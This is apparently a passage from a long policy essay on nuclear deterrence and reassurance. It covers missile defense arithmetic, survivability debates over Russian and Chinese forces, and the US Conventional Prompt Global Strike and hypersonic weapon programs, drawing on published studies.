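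Libya shows how a change of government can undo an assurance. Before Muammar al-Gadhafi dismantled his nuclear program in 2003, he repeatedly sought and received American assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, according to Cebul and colleagues. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his regime. Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" reneged, and American officials could answer that the 2011 uprising had changed the situation. But because situations usually change, that answer is unlikely to comfort the next government that receives an assurance.

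A reputation for restraint can make an assurance more believable if later leaders will value that reputation too much to give it up. Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria, bound Germany into a series of treaties, and so delayed an alliance between France and Russia. His successors then undid this work. Jervis was less impressed with Bismarck, whose earlier wars had made other powers distrust his later efforts to keep the peace.

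### What the experiments found

Much of the research on assurances concerns coercion, in which one state threatens to punish another unless it complies. The threatened state has no reason to comply unless it believes it will then be left alone. Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarizes Reid Pauly's argument that making that assurance believable is a type of commitment problem that many scholars overlook because they assume the assurance is automatic.

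Cebul and colleagues argue that a coercer's power makes its threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, so it can also more easily come back with further demands. They tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,028 US citizens. All respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened "active measures" if the United States refused and said that it looked forward to peaceful relations.

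The researchers then varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Chinese superiority made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible. A record of restraint toward Vietnam made the assurance more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they found both the threat and the assurance credible.

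In the scenario, unlike the missile defense dispute, Americans were judging China and the assurance came with a demand. Still, by this theory, the United States was in an awkward position in 2002. It was by far the strongest military power, so it particularly needed a record of restraint, but it had just left the ABM Treaty. Although the withdrawal was legal, it gave Russia and China reason to doubt that a promise with no legal force would last.

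Jervis blamed the security dilemma partly on failures of empathy. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) used a survey experiment on the public in China and the United States to test whether taking the other side's perspective helps. They found patterns of thought consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more strongly among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. A person who imagines the view from Beijing may decide that Beijing is frightened, or that it is preparing to fight. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese habits of judgment, also warns against treating empathy as a simple cure for misperception.

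People also read the same signal differently. In an experiment on members of Israel's parliament, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) found that costly signals affected members' judgments of a state's resolve. How credible a signal seemed depended more on a member's general outlook on foreign policy than on military or political experience. That study was about willingness to fight. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun (2020) studied reassurance, using survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Americans most likely to change their minds in response to a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart.

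The earlier calculation can illustrate why. Suppose a hawk starts out only 20% confident that American aims are limited. If the hawk agrees with everyone else about what each kind of state would do, American acceptance of the cap raises that confidence to 67%. But the hawk may also suspect that an advantage-seeking state would accept the cap half the time and plan to cheat, in which case confidence rises only to 29%. A lower starting point makes the hawk slower to change their mind, but hawks and doves can end up further apart than before because they interpret the acceptance differently.

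Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having people play it in a laboratory. Cooperative signals increased trust, as the model predicts, but players cooperated less often than predicted, and their cooperation depended on how much trust there was at the start. The results give some support to the mechanism, but less reason to expect it to work between two governments that begin with decades of suspicion.

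It is unclear how much these survey results apply to leaders. Respondents spend a few minutes on an invented crisis and face no consequences for their answers, while a president or general secretary reads intelligence reports, hears from military services that want larger budgets, and has dealt with the other side for years. Cebul and colleagues accept that experienced officials tend to think further ahead than the public, but argue that this makes their test harder to pass, because ordinary people are more likely to focus on the immediate threat. A subset of their respondents chosen to resemble policymakers also gave similar results. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of treatments given to both elites and the public, and found that political scientists had overstated the differences between the two groups.

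That answers the complaint that ordinary people reason in a wholly different way from leaders, but none of these experiments questioned the few people who decide Russian and Chinese nuclear policy. Leaders also decide in groups. In a large experiment that Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues published in 2025, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. An experiment can show that greater power makes an assurance less believable to the people in the sample, but not how much of Putin's change of tone by 2007 came from American power, the dispute over the European sites, or something else.

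Archives give more direct evidence of what officials thought. *The Damocles Delusion* analyzed the available Cold War documents in the State Department's published record of American foreign policy. It found that a greater sense of American power went together with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents alone cannot show that the first caused the second, but experiments on Americans pointed in the same direction. If powerful states do become more fearful, Washington may have been sincerely alarmed by a few North Korean missiles. Its rivals would have found that hard to believe, and the suspicious Chinese argument that Yuan described started from that disbelief.

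### Whether a state has to assume the worst

Scholars known as offensive realists argue that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and so must plan for the worst. If they are right, assurances are close to worthless, and even two benign states will compete. The commitment problem appears to support their view, since no state can rule out that its rival will have a hostile government in twenty years.

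But states do not behave this way consistently. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each saw the other's rearmament as good for its own security, although either could in principle have turned hostile. States also change their views of enemies. By the mid-1970s, Jervis noted, 36% of American military officers thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether the Soviet Union wanted to take over the whole world or only to expand.

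The end of the Cold War is probably the best evidence that a state can reassure its rivals through its conduct. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to match him, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Western fear of the Soviet Union declined sharply while its nuclear arsenal was still enormous, which is hard to explain unless Western leaders had changed their minds about Soviet aims. Gorbachev's actions would have severely set back a leader still planning to dominate Europe, even if the failing Soviet economy left him few alternatives.

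Besides costing money, planning for the worst can leave both sides less safe, because new missiles that a government buys as insurance may persuade its rival that it is hostile. Jervis thought that governments unaware of this would tend to demand more security than they could get. He also argued that nuclear powers can usually be patient, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than building the means to destroy one. Patience has its own risks, and he gave the example of Britain, which treated Hitler for years as a man with limited grievances.

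How much caution is reasonable depends on how long a state can safely wait. Russia in 2002 could wait for some time, while China had far less room for error. A government that was 92% confident of limited American aims would still have faced an 8% chance that it was wrong, and might well have built more missiles to avoid losing its deterrent. A Chinese decision to build more missiles would therefore not have proved that Beijing thought the Americans were lying.

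## How much retaliation a missile shield could stop

To judge how long they could safely wait, Russia and China had to estimate how many of their warheads would reach the United States after an American first strike. Outsiders cannot calculate that number reliably, and the governments may not be able to either. But simple arithmetic shows why the same 44 interceptors could undermine China's deterrent while barely affecting Russia's, and which assumptions matter most.

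### The calculation

Suppose that S warheads survive a first strike and the victim launches them all. The defender has I interceptors and fires k of them at each warhead, and each shot has a probability p of destroying its target. A warhead gets past all k shots with probability (1 − p)^k, and the defender can engage only I/k warheads before running out of interceptors. The average number of warheads that arrive is therefore

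S − min(S, I/k) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The formula is right only if the shots are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely, and if the defender can tell every warhead from every decoy. Both assumptions make the defense look more effective than it would be.

The American Physical Society expects GMD's operators to fire four or five of their 44 interceptors at each object that could be a warhead. It counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. Reasonable starting values are therefore k = 4 interceptors per target and a p = 0.5 chance that each interceptor hits. With these values, the defender can engage 11 warheads and has about a 94% chance of destroying each one.

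If a first strike destroyed 90% of China's 2001 force of about 20 single-warhead missiles, two would remain. On average, 0.125 warheads would arrive, and the chance that any arrived would be about 12%. An equally successful strike on 1,500 Russian warheads, the bottom of the range Putin had proposed, would leave 150. The defender would run out of interceptors after engaging 11 of them, and about 140 would arrive. Engaging all 150 would take 600 interceptors, and about nine warheads would still get through.

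| Warheads launched at the United States | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (China after a first strike) | 0.125 | 12% |
| 11 (the most the defender can engage) | 0.7 | 51% |
| 20 (China's whole force) | 9.7 | 100% |
| 150 (Russia after a first strike) | 139.7 | 100% |

The shield would be nearly useless against China's whole force, because about ten warheads would still land on American cities. A first strike without a shield would not protect the United States either, because two Chinese warheads would survive it. If the United States struck first and then used the shield against those two, there would be an 88% chance that neither got through.

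Strategists call this combination damage limitation. Glaser and Fetter (2016) thought that whether the United States should keep and improve this capability against China was central to its nuclear strategy, but had received little public attention. The question has received plenty of attention in Beijing. Zhao's *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* describes the fear that Li Bin raised as long-standing there.

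A first strike probably helps the defender more than the formula suggests, because the formula accounts only for the reduced number of warheads. A country that has just lost most of its missiles, and perhaps its command posts and communications, may fire the rest at intervals as orders get through. The defender would then have time to see whether one interceptor has hit its target before firing another. A planned attack could begin by striking the radars that guide the interceptors, but a government with only two missiles left is unlikely to fire one at a radar.

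Some American experts want a defense that could stop retaliation by a country that has already been hit. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, list the smaller attacks these experts hope to stop, including a North Korean attack, an accidental launch, and "a ragged retaliation."

### Decoys, tests and shared faults

Perfect sorting is the less realistic of the two assumptions. An attacker can release balloons as decoys and hide the warhead in another balloon that looks like them. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China had been working on countermeasures for decades and would probably sell them.

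Suppose each of the two surviving Chinese missiles releases ten convincing decoys with its warhead. The defender then faces 22 objects and can fire only two interceptors at each. Each warhead has a 25% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does rises from 12% to 44%. With 21 decoys per warhead, the defender gets one shot at each object, which raises that chance to 75%. A first strike would do little to solve this problem, because every surviving missile would still carry its own decoys.

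It is harder to say how well real decoys would work. Dean Wilkening, a missile defense analyst, wrote in a chapter for Carnegie (2013) that critics tend to assume clever decoys and a crude defense, while advocates assume the reverse. In his view, any defense can be countered and any countermeasure can be overcome, so the outcome depends on who is ahead when a war starts. The same American system might cope with North Korean decoys and fail against Russian ones. Wilkening also gave the interceptors some credit for their successful tests, because they had to pick out the mock warhead from the spent rocket stage and other debris.

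The American Physical Society has less confidence in the GMD interceptors. When tests included decoys, the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no GMD test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures, and only two had used targets of ICBM range. For every successful intercept, the testers had picked a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They had fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, when they fired two. The Navy, by comparison, fired its Trident II submarine missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still tests it about five times a year. A GMD test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure is embarrassing, so the program has little incentive to test often or make the tests harder.

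Even if the tests had been realistic, 20 would be too few to estimate the system's success rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, a system that hits 11 times out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 34 to 74%. The chance that at least one of the two Chinese warheads gets through is 34% at the lower success rate and 1% at the higher one.

Shared faults could matter more than either figure. Firing four interceptors at a warhead helps a great deal if they fail for unrelated reasons, but not at all if they all have the same design flaw or steer toward the same decoy balloon. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of working but they all worked or failed together, a warhead would have a 50% chance of getting through whether the defender fired one or twenty. Wilkening reported that the causes of GMD's test failures up to 2010 were largely unrelated, and that some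 people had therefore put its single-shot effectiveness at about 50% against simple targets. But those failures happened in separate tests, often years apart, whereas in a war all the interceptors would depend on the same few radars and the same judgment about which object was the warhead.

An attacker might also blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the ultra-high-frequency radars that GMD uses for tracking could not follow objects in or behind it. Even an intercepted warhead might explode and have this effect. According to the American Physical Society, North Korea could cause such explosions, and they could potentially defeat any midcourse defense now deployed or planned.

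In its 2025 study, the society assessed whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It did not consider Russian or Chinese missiles. The society concluded that American capabilities against such a North Korean attack were low and would probably stay low. Space-based interceptors did not change that conclusion. In principle, stopping one liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit. Stopping one solid-fueled Hwasong-18, which burns out sooner, would take at least 1,600. A salvo of ten would require ten times as many.

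The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the study when it came out in 2022, as Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported. The Pentagon's independent testing office has judged GMD more favorably than the physicists did, finding that the system had demonstrated an ability to defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some capability against a threat that simple, and the disagreement is mostly about whether a North Korean attack would be that simple.

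Even on its generous assumptions, the formula partly supports the pessimists. If North Korea fired ten missiles with one warhead each, there would be a 48% chance that at least one got through. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, according to Lamb and Grego, and engaging ten would use 40 of the 44 interceptors. They also consider an unauthorized attack by one Russian submarine with 16 missiles and about 100 warheads, of which roughly 90 would get through. The shield might well fail against some of the attacks its supporters wanted it to stop, and still do well against a Chinese force that had already lost nine out of ten missiles.

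### Whether interceptors in Europe could catch Russian missiles

The calculation also assumes that an interceptor can reach its target. This is roughly true of interceptors in Alaska, which lies near the northern routes that missiles would take to the United States. In the dispute over American interceptors in Poland and Romania, the main technical issue was whether they could reach their targets.

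A missile flying from western Russia to Washington heads away from Poland at about seven kilometers per second, so an interceptor launched from there has to chase it. Wilkening (2012) found in *Does Missile Defence in Europe Threaten Russia?* that SM-3 interceptors launched from in or around Europe could not catch Russian land- or submarine-launched missiles. In his chapter for Carnegie, he put the speed of the later SM-3 versions at about 4.5 kilometers per second.

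American and Russian scientists reached a similar conclusion in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021). They considered only whether an interceptor launched from Poland could reach a Russian missile flying from a silo field at Vypolzovo to Washington in time, not whether it would hit. The interceptor would need to fly faster than 5.5 kilometers per second. The United States had never published the actual speed of its SM-3 interceptor, but it had offered to let Russian experts measure it with their own equipment. RAND (2015) also found that the European system, after the Obama administration canceled its last phase, did not affect Russia's deterrent.

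The finding does not cover the Bush administration's plan to put ten larger interceptors in Poland, which had angered Putin in 2007. According to the National Academy of Sciences, these interceptors, with speeds of 5.5 to 6 kilometers per second, could at least in theory have reached Russian ICBMs. A Russian officer who said so in 2007 therefore had some basis for the claim. At four shots per warhead, ten interceptors could have engaged only two or three warheads, but Russian leaders also worried that more interceptors might be added.

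Wilkening thought that SM-3s based in or near the continental United States could in principle intercept Russian missiles, if the kill vehicle could maneuver enough and other sensors could guide it. SM-3s are mainly deployed on Navy ships, so an assurance based on where the interceptors are today holds only while the ships stay there.

Podvig (2012), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, went further than any of these studies and called American missile defense "largely irrelevant" to Russia's actual security. He was right on the numbers, provided that Russia could count on having about 150 warheads left.

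### How many weapons would survive

Six years earlier, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) had argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that Russia could not count on this. They ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces, using unclassified formulas that defense analysts had relied on for decades. In the model, they aimed the most accurate American warheads at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, because they thought Russia's radars would miss both.

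In Lieber and Press's model, an American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. The result held when they made American weapons 20% less accurate, when they assumed that only 70% of them worked, and when they made Russian silos 50% harder. They argued that Russia's leaders could no longer rely on having a deterrent that would survive, but they did not claim that a real attack would be sure to succeed or that one was likely.

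The result was largely due to the poor state of Russia's forces. Russian missile submarines had gone on about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000, so all nine submarines were usually in port. The mobile missiles rarely left their bases. China's position was worse. Its 18 ICBMs were kept unfueled in fixed silos, with their warheads in storage. Fueling took an estimated two hours, and China had no advanced early-warning system. Lieber and Press thought a first strike on China could succeed even if Chinese forces were already on alert.

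Podvig replied in a blog post, *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Podvig, 2006), and then in print, in *Open to question* (Podvig, 2006). He pointed out that American forces had shrunk by similar proportions since the Cold War, so Russia's cuts alone did not show decay. Russia had tested its new Topol-M missile 15 times with one failure. He also rejected the idea that Russian leaders might not learn of an attack until the warheads exploded. He argued that missiles fired from the Pacific, where Russia's radar coverage had a gap, could not reach all the targets a first strike would have to destroy.

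His most important objection concerned the mobile missiles. Even if Russia cut its land-based missiles to 150, about half would probably be on trucks. Some evidence suggested that Russia normally kept no more than a quarter of its mobile missiles in the field. Podvig thought the real figure might be lower, but doubted that it was zero. Lieber and Press replied in the comments under his post that experts had told them of periods when apparently none were in the field. They added that another analyst, Bruce Blair, had observed several years earlier that Russia struggled to disperse even one regiment of nine missiles.

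The formula's result depends heavily on how many mobile missiles were in the field. If a quarter of 75 mobile missiles, or about 19, survived with one warhead each, about nine warheads would get past 44 interceptors. If only Blair's nine missiles were in the field, the average would drop to about 0.6, and the chance that none arrived would be better than even. Russia's position would then start to resemble China's. A single submarine at sea would make Russia's position clearly different again, because most of its warheads would get through whatever happened on land.

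Everyone agreed that warning would change the result. Podvig noted that Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension before any attack, which would give them time to disperse their missiles. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), the longer version of the argument, said that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. So the model described a surprise attack on Russia in peacetime, ordered by an American president with no evident reason to attack. Such an attack is unlikely, but military planners are trained to worry about it. Dispersing the missiles in a crisis is also dangerous, since the other side may read it as preparation for an attack.

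Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* later judged that neither country yet had the technology to destroy the weapons that the other hides on submarines, trucks and aircraft. Lieber and Press, however, wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that they had probably understated American capabilities, and that Washington was seeking to defeat enemy nuclear forces by every available means, including missile defense, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Russian and Chinese strategists also worried that the first strike might be non-nuclear.

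One reader of Podvig's post objected to a different line in the 2006 article, where Lieber and Press wrote that a "relatively modest or inefficient" missile defense could probably stop the few weapons left after a first strike. The reader wondered what the United States would gain if one surviving warhead might still destroy a major city. The Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer made the same case in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press. He argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter, because no foreseeable American interest would be worth the assured loss of a city. He therefore expected neither Russia nor China to do much about the imbalance. That forecast has held up poorly. The argument behind it is stronger, but it assumes that the loss is assured, which is no longer true if an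 American interceptor might stop the warhead.

### China's reliance on doubt

China had never had an assured ability to retaliate. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified exchange model to simulate nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. Because Beijing had tolerated this for decades, he concluded that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

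Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, called the basis of Chinese strategy "first strike uncertainty." To deter an attack, China needed the attacker to be sufficiently unsure of destroying all of China's missiles, even if China itself could not be sure that they would survive.

A small shield removes much of this doubt. Suppose that each of 20 Chinese missiles has a 10% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. An attacker without a shield faces an 88% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker has 44 interceptors that work as the formula assumes, the chance that any warhead arrives falls to about 12%. China would need a much larger force to make up the loss with missiles of the same kind. With 200 missiles, about 20 would survive the attack and about ten of those would get through the shield.

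Wu's history can support either side of the argument about assurances. If China lived with doubts about its ability to retaliate for half a century, American officials had some reason to think it could also live with a few dozen unreliable interceptors. But a small shield can do the most harm to a country with so little ability to retaliate. Wu (2015) took the second view, writing that even a small American system could potentially neutralize China's deterrent.

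China's force has changed since those models. The American Physical Society counted 112 mobile ICBMs, and China may also have been building several hundred new silos. If a tenth of the mobile missiles survived with one warhead each, the defender could still just about engage them all, but there would be about an even chance that at least one got through. The society expected planned American interceptors to far outnumber the Chinese missiles that could survive a first strike, but only if ship-based interceptors helped defend American territory.

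### Why the two sides count differently

The estimates for two surviving Chinese warheads vary widely, and nothing in the public record rules out any of them.

| Assumption about 44 interceptors | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot works 74% of the time | 0.01 | 1% |
| Each shot works 50% of the time | 0.125 | 12% |
| Each shot works 34% of the time | 0.4 | 34% |
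| 50%, with ten convincing decoys per warhead | 0.5 | 44% |
| 50%, and all the interceptors share any fault | 1 | 50% |

An American official deciding whether the shield keeps the United States safe should look toward the bottom of the table and count only what the system does reliably, because overestimating it could mean losing a city. A Chinese officer deciding whether 20 missiles are enough should look toward the top, because overestimating how many would get through could leave China without a deterrent in a crisis, while underestimating it would mean spending money on missiles China did not need. Their figures can differ by a factor of 50 even if both are careful and honest.

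This is why the usual American reply, that the system barely works, did little to reassure Russia and China. The American Physical Society noted that a defense against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to give decisive protection, but it affects rivals immediately. *US ballistic missile defenses, 2019* (2019) made the same point and added that the possibility of future improvement is enough to affect them.

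The estimates diverge further because Chinese planners also consider what the United States might build later. According to Zhao, some Chinese experts understand that current American defenses do not seriously threaten China's deterrent, but the mainstream view is that a much more capable system could come later. Wu likewise reported that arguments about decoys did not settle the matter for China, because the program's future was unpredictable.

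American publicity added to the problem. The Missile Defense Agency has said that its tests send the world a "credible message" about the ability to defeat missiles, which should make missiles less attractive to potential adversaries. This can work on North Korea only if its leaders believe the interceptors hit, so Washington could hardly tell Beijing in the same years that they would probably miss.

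Counting only China's worst case also leaves out how the American president, whom China has to deter, would judge the risk. A president ought to look at the worst case for the United States, which is at the bottom of the table. If presidents can be relied on to do that, even a few surviving Chinese missiles should deter them, as Sauer argued.

China could not be sure that American leaders would recognize the shield's limits. The American Physical Society said that its low opinion of the system contradicted high-profile comments by Trump, former defense secretary Leon Panetta and others. A president who believed such comments might become less cautious in a crisis, as Li Bin had feared. The shield would then weaken deterrence without being able to stop the missiles, leaving American cities in as much danger as Chinese ones.

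## Conventional Prompt Global Strike and the fear of a non-nuclear disarming attack

The estimates for two surviving Chinese missiles assumed that the United States had already destroyed the other eighteen, presumably with nuclear weapons. Russian and Chinese strategists feared that Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS), the fast non-nuclear strike program that the Pentagon had pursued since 2003, might also be able to destroy their nuclear missiles, leaving their governments to decide whether to start a nuclear war. American officials said they wanted a small number of these weapons for purposes such as destroying a North Korean missile on its launcher.

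### From converted Trident missiles to regional weapons

In its 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, the Bush administration put precision conventional weapons and long-range nuclear missiles into a single category, "offensive strike." The Pentagon then made Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, responsible for planning prompt global strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021). The same command also became responsible for integrating missile defenses around the world.

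General James Cartwright, who led Strategic Command from 2004 to 2007, wanted to know what share of the targets in the American strategic war plan could be assigned to conventional weapons. An industry analyst estimated 10 to 30%. A later commander, General Kevin Chilton, thought conventional warheads could not replace nuclear ones because they did not inspire the same fear, and saw them as an extra option for a few critical targets. This view became the usual American position. But a Russian officer who followed the debate would have noticed that the debate began with a list of nuclear targets, many of them presumably in Russia.

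The Navy had the quickest way to get such a weapon. In March 2006 it began publicly discussing putting conventional warheads on Trident missiles, which until then had carried only nuclear ones. Each of 12 submarines would carry 22 nuclear-armed missiles and two converted ones. Each converted missile would have four conventional warheads, for a total of 96 across the 12 submarines. One type of warhead would scatter tungsten rods over an area of up to 3,000 square feet. Another might destroy a bunker if it landed close enough.

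Congress refused to fund the Trident conversion in two successive budgets. Members worried that Russia might detect the launch of a conventional Trident and mistake it for a nuclear attack. The Navy could do little to remove the doubt, because it would fire both kinds of missile from the same submarines, which rely on staying hidden. Congress was still open to prompt strike in general, so it put $100 million into a shared research account for 2008 and paid the National Academy of Sciences to study the alternatives.

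The Pentagon turned to boost-glide weapons. A rocket accelerates a glider to several times the speed of sound, and the glider then steers through the upper atmosphere instead of following the high arc of a ballistic missile. The Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2, which was meant to have global range, failed both its test flights, in 2010 and 2011. An Army glider designed for a shorter range flew 2,400 miles across the Pacific in November 2011. Controllers destroyed the next one four seconds after launch in 2014 because the rocket had a fault, but a smaller version flew successfully in 2017.

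By then the Pentagon had dropped "global" from the program's name and was planning for regional wars. It asked for $181 million for the work in the 2017 budget and $3.2 billion across the Army, Navy and Air Force in the 2021 budget. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said in 2018 that he saw hypersonic weapons as tactical rather than strategic.

The Army now has the first of these weapons, the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile. On November 30, 2026, Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programs, as saying that the first battery was "fully fielded," three years late. The battery is based in Washington state and has four launchers, each carrying two missiles with a range of 3,500 kilometers, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to deploy first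 operational Dark Eagle hypersonic missile*. Two more batteries are on the way. Lozano had made a similar forecast in March, which Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported was at odds with recent Pentagon assessments that the missile needed more testing. The Army and Navy launched another of the missiles from Florida eight days later.

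The Navy plans to use the same glider but is 24 months behind schedule in fitting the missiles to its three Zumwalt-class destroyers (Naval Today, *GAO*, 2026). It is planning a storage site in Virginia for the missiles that those ships and Virginia-class submarines will carry (Gossrow, *U.S. Navy to Build Hypersonic Weapon Facility at NWS Yorktown*, 2026). The Air Force awarded a $694 million contract in October to produce ARRW, a glider that bombers will launch (Harper, *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program with $694M contract*, 2026).

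### What Washington said the weapons were for

In *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2013), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, identified four missions that the Obama administration was considering: stopping North Korea or a future nuclear-armed Iran from using its weapons, destroying anti-satellite weapons, breaking through air and coastal defenses, and killing terrorist leaders. A Pentagon advisory board had described similar cases in 2009, such as a meeting of terrorist leaders in a neutral country or a rogue state threatening an American ally with a nuclear weapon.

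China was the main example for the second and third of Acton's missions, so Washington could not say that CPGS had nothing to do with China, as it could about missile defense. It offered a narrower assurance that the weapons would be too few to affect the nuclear balance. During the New START negotiations, the Obama administration told Russia that it did not plan to aim the weapons at Russia and would not deploy enough of them to threaten the Russian deterrent. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, told the Senate that the number would be "very small" compared with American strategic forces as a whole. Beijing did not fully trust such assurances, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Views on Prompt Global Strike* (2013).

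One reason to doubt the promise of small numbers was that the Pentagon had not decided which missions it wanted the weapons for. A handful of missiles might be enough to strike terrorist leaders, but suppressing Chinese air defenses could take a great many. Gates had been describing the plans of 2010, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that the weapons would no longer serve as a "niche" capability as the emphasis shifted toward defenses like China's.

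Some of the stated missions also seemed unconvincing. To kill a terrorist leader with a missile from thousands of kilometers away, the United States would need intelligence good enough to convince a president within minutes to order the strike. Acton suggested that American agencies look for past cases in which only the lack of a fast long-range weapon had stopped them from acting. A rival that found the official reasons weak would naturally look for another, as suspicious Chinese observers had done with missile defense.

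### Whether the weapons could disarm a nuclear power

Reaching the target quickly is the easiest part of a disarming attack. At Mach 5, or about 1.5 kilometers per second at high altitude, a weapon would cover 3,500 kilometers in just under 40 minutes, and at twice that speed in about 20. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes two to three hours to fly 2,800 kilometers. Acton thought surprise would matter more than speed against China, because a war would probably follow a long crisis. Gliders are well suited to surprise because, although a satellite could detect the rocket launch, the glider then flies too low for early-warning radars to follow it.

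Range is more of a constraint, because a Dark Eagle battery cannot reach a missile field in Russia or China from its home base. The Army would have to move it to a country such as Japan, where China would probably see it arrive, whereas a submarine could come close without being seen.

A conventional weapon would have much more trouble destroying a missile silo than reaching it, because it needs something close to a direct hit. A nuclear warhead can miss by a hundred meters and still crush a silo. The Navy's 2022 budget documents described the targets for its weapon as "soft and medium-hardened," and silos are among the hardest targets. Engineers hoped the Trident warhead would land within 10 meters of its target, and a Pentagon advisory board thought a proposed submarine missile could do better than 5 meters. Both depended at least partly on GPS signals, which an enemy can jam.

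An illustrative calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose a conventional warhead disables a silo only if it lands within 3 meters of the center of the lid. If half of all warheads land within *c* meters of the aim point, the chance that any one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((3/c)²)

The table gives the number of weapons needed for at least a 90% chance of disabling each silo, assuming every weapon works and none is shot down. The 20 silos represent China's force in 2001, and the 300 represent the several hundred that China may have been building more recently.

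| Half of warheads land within | Chance that one warhead succeeds | Weapons per silo | For 20 silos | For 300 silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 6% | 37 | 740 | 11,100 |
| 5 meters | 22% | 10 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 3 meters | 50% | 4 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 2 meters | 79% | 2 | 40 | 600 |

At the accuracy the engineers hoped for, the 96 conventional Trident warheads could have covered only two silos. With 3-meter accuracy they could have covered all of China's, though the Navy expected only eight of the missiles, carrying 32 warheads, to be within range of their targets at any time. Attacking 300 silos would take 1,200 weapons even with 3-meter accuracy, and three Dark Eagle batteries have 24 missiles ready to fire. Gates's "very small" number, if it held, therefore protected a large force well but a small one much less. Improving accuracy from 5 meters to 2 would also cut the number of weapons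 needed by four-fifths, and satellites cannot observe the accuracy of a missile in its canister.

A promise about CPGS also did not cover the other precision weapons the United States already had. Four converted American submarines can carry up to 154 Tomahawks each, or 616 in total. Acton (2013) noted in *Silver Bullet?* that Russian and Chinese concerns extended to all American high-precision conventional weapons. Cruise missiles are slower than CPGS weapons and their warheads are not designed to break open silos, but there are far more of them.

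Mobile launchers are the biggest obstacle to a non-nuclear disarming attack. A truck driving at 40 kilometers per hour moves about 13 kilometers during a missile's 20-minute flight, so the attacker has to keep track of it and send the weapon new directions on the way. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew almost 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without one confirmed kill. Surveillance aircraft might find the trucks, but if they could fly safely over Russia or China, arming them would be simpler than firing a missile from another continent. In 2013, Acton thought that CPGS would make sense against mobile targets only with a network of radar satellites, which would probably cost about ten times as much as the weapons, and the United States had repeatedly canceled plans for one. Better tracking from space would change this part of his assessment more than a faster missile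 would.

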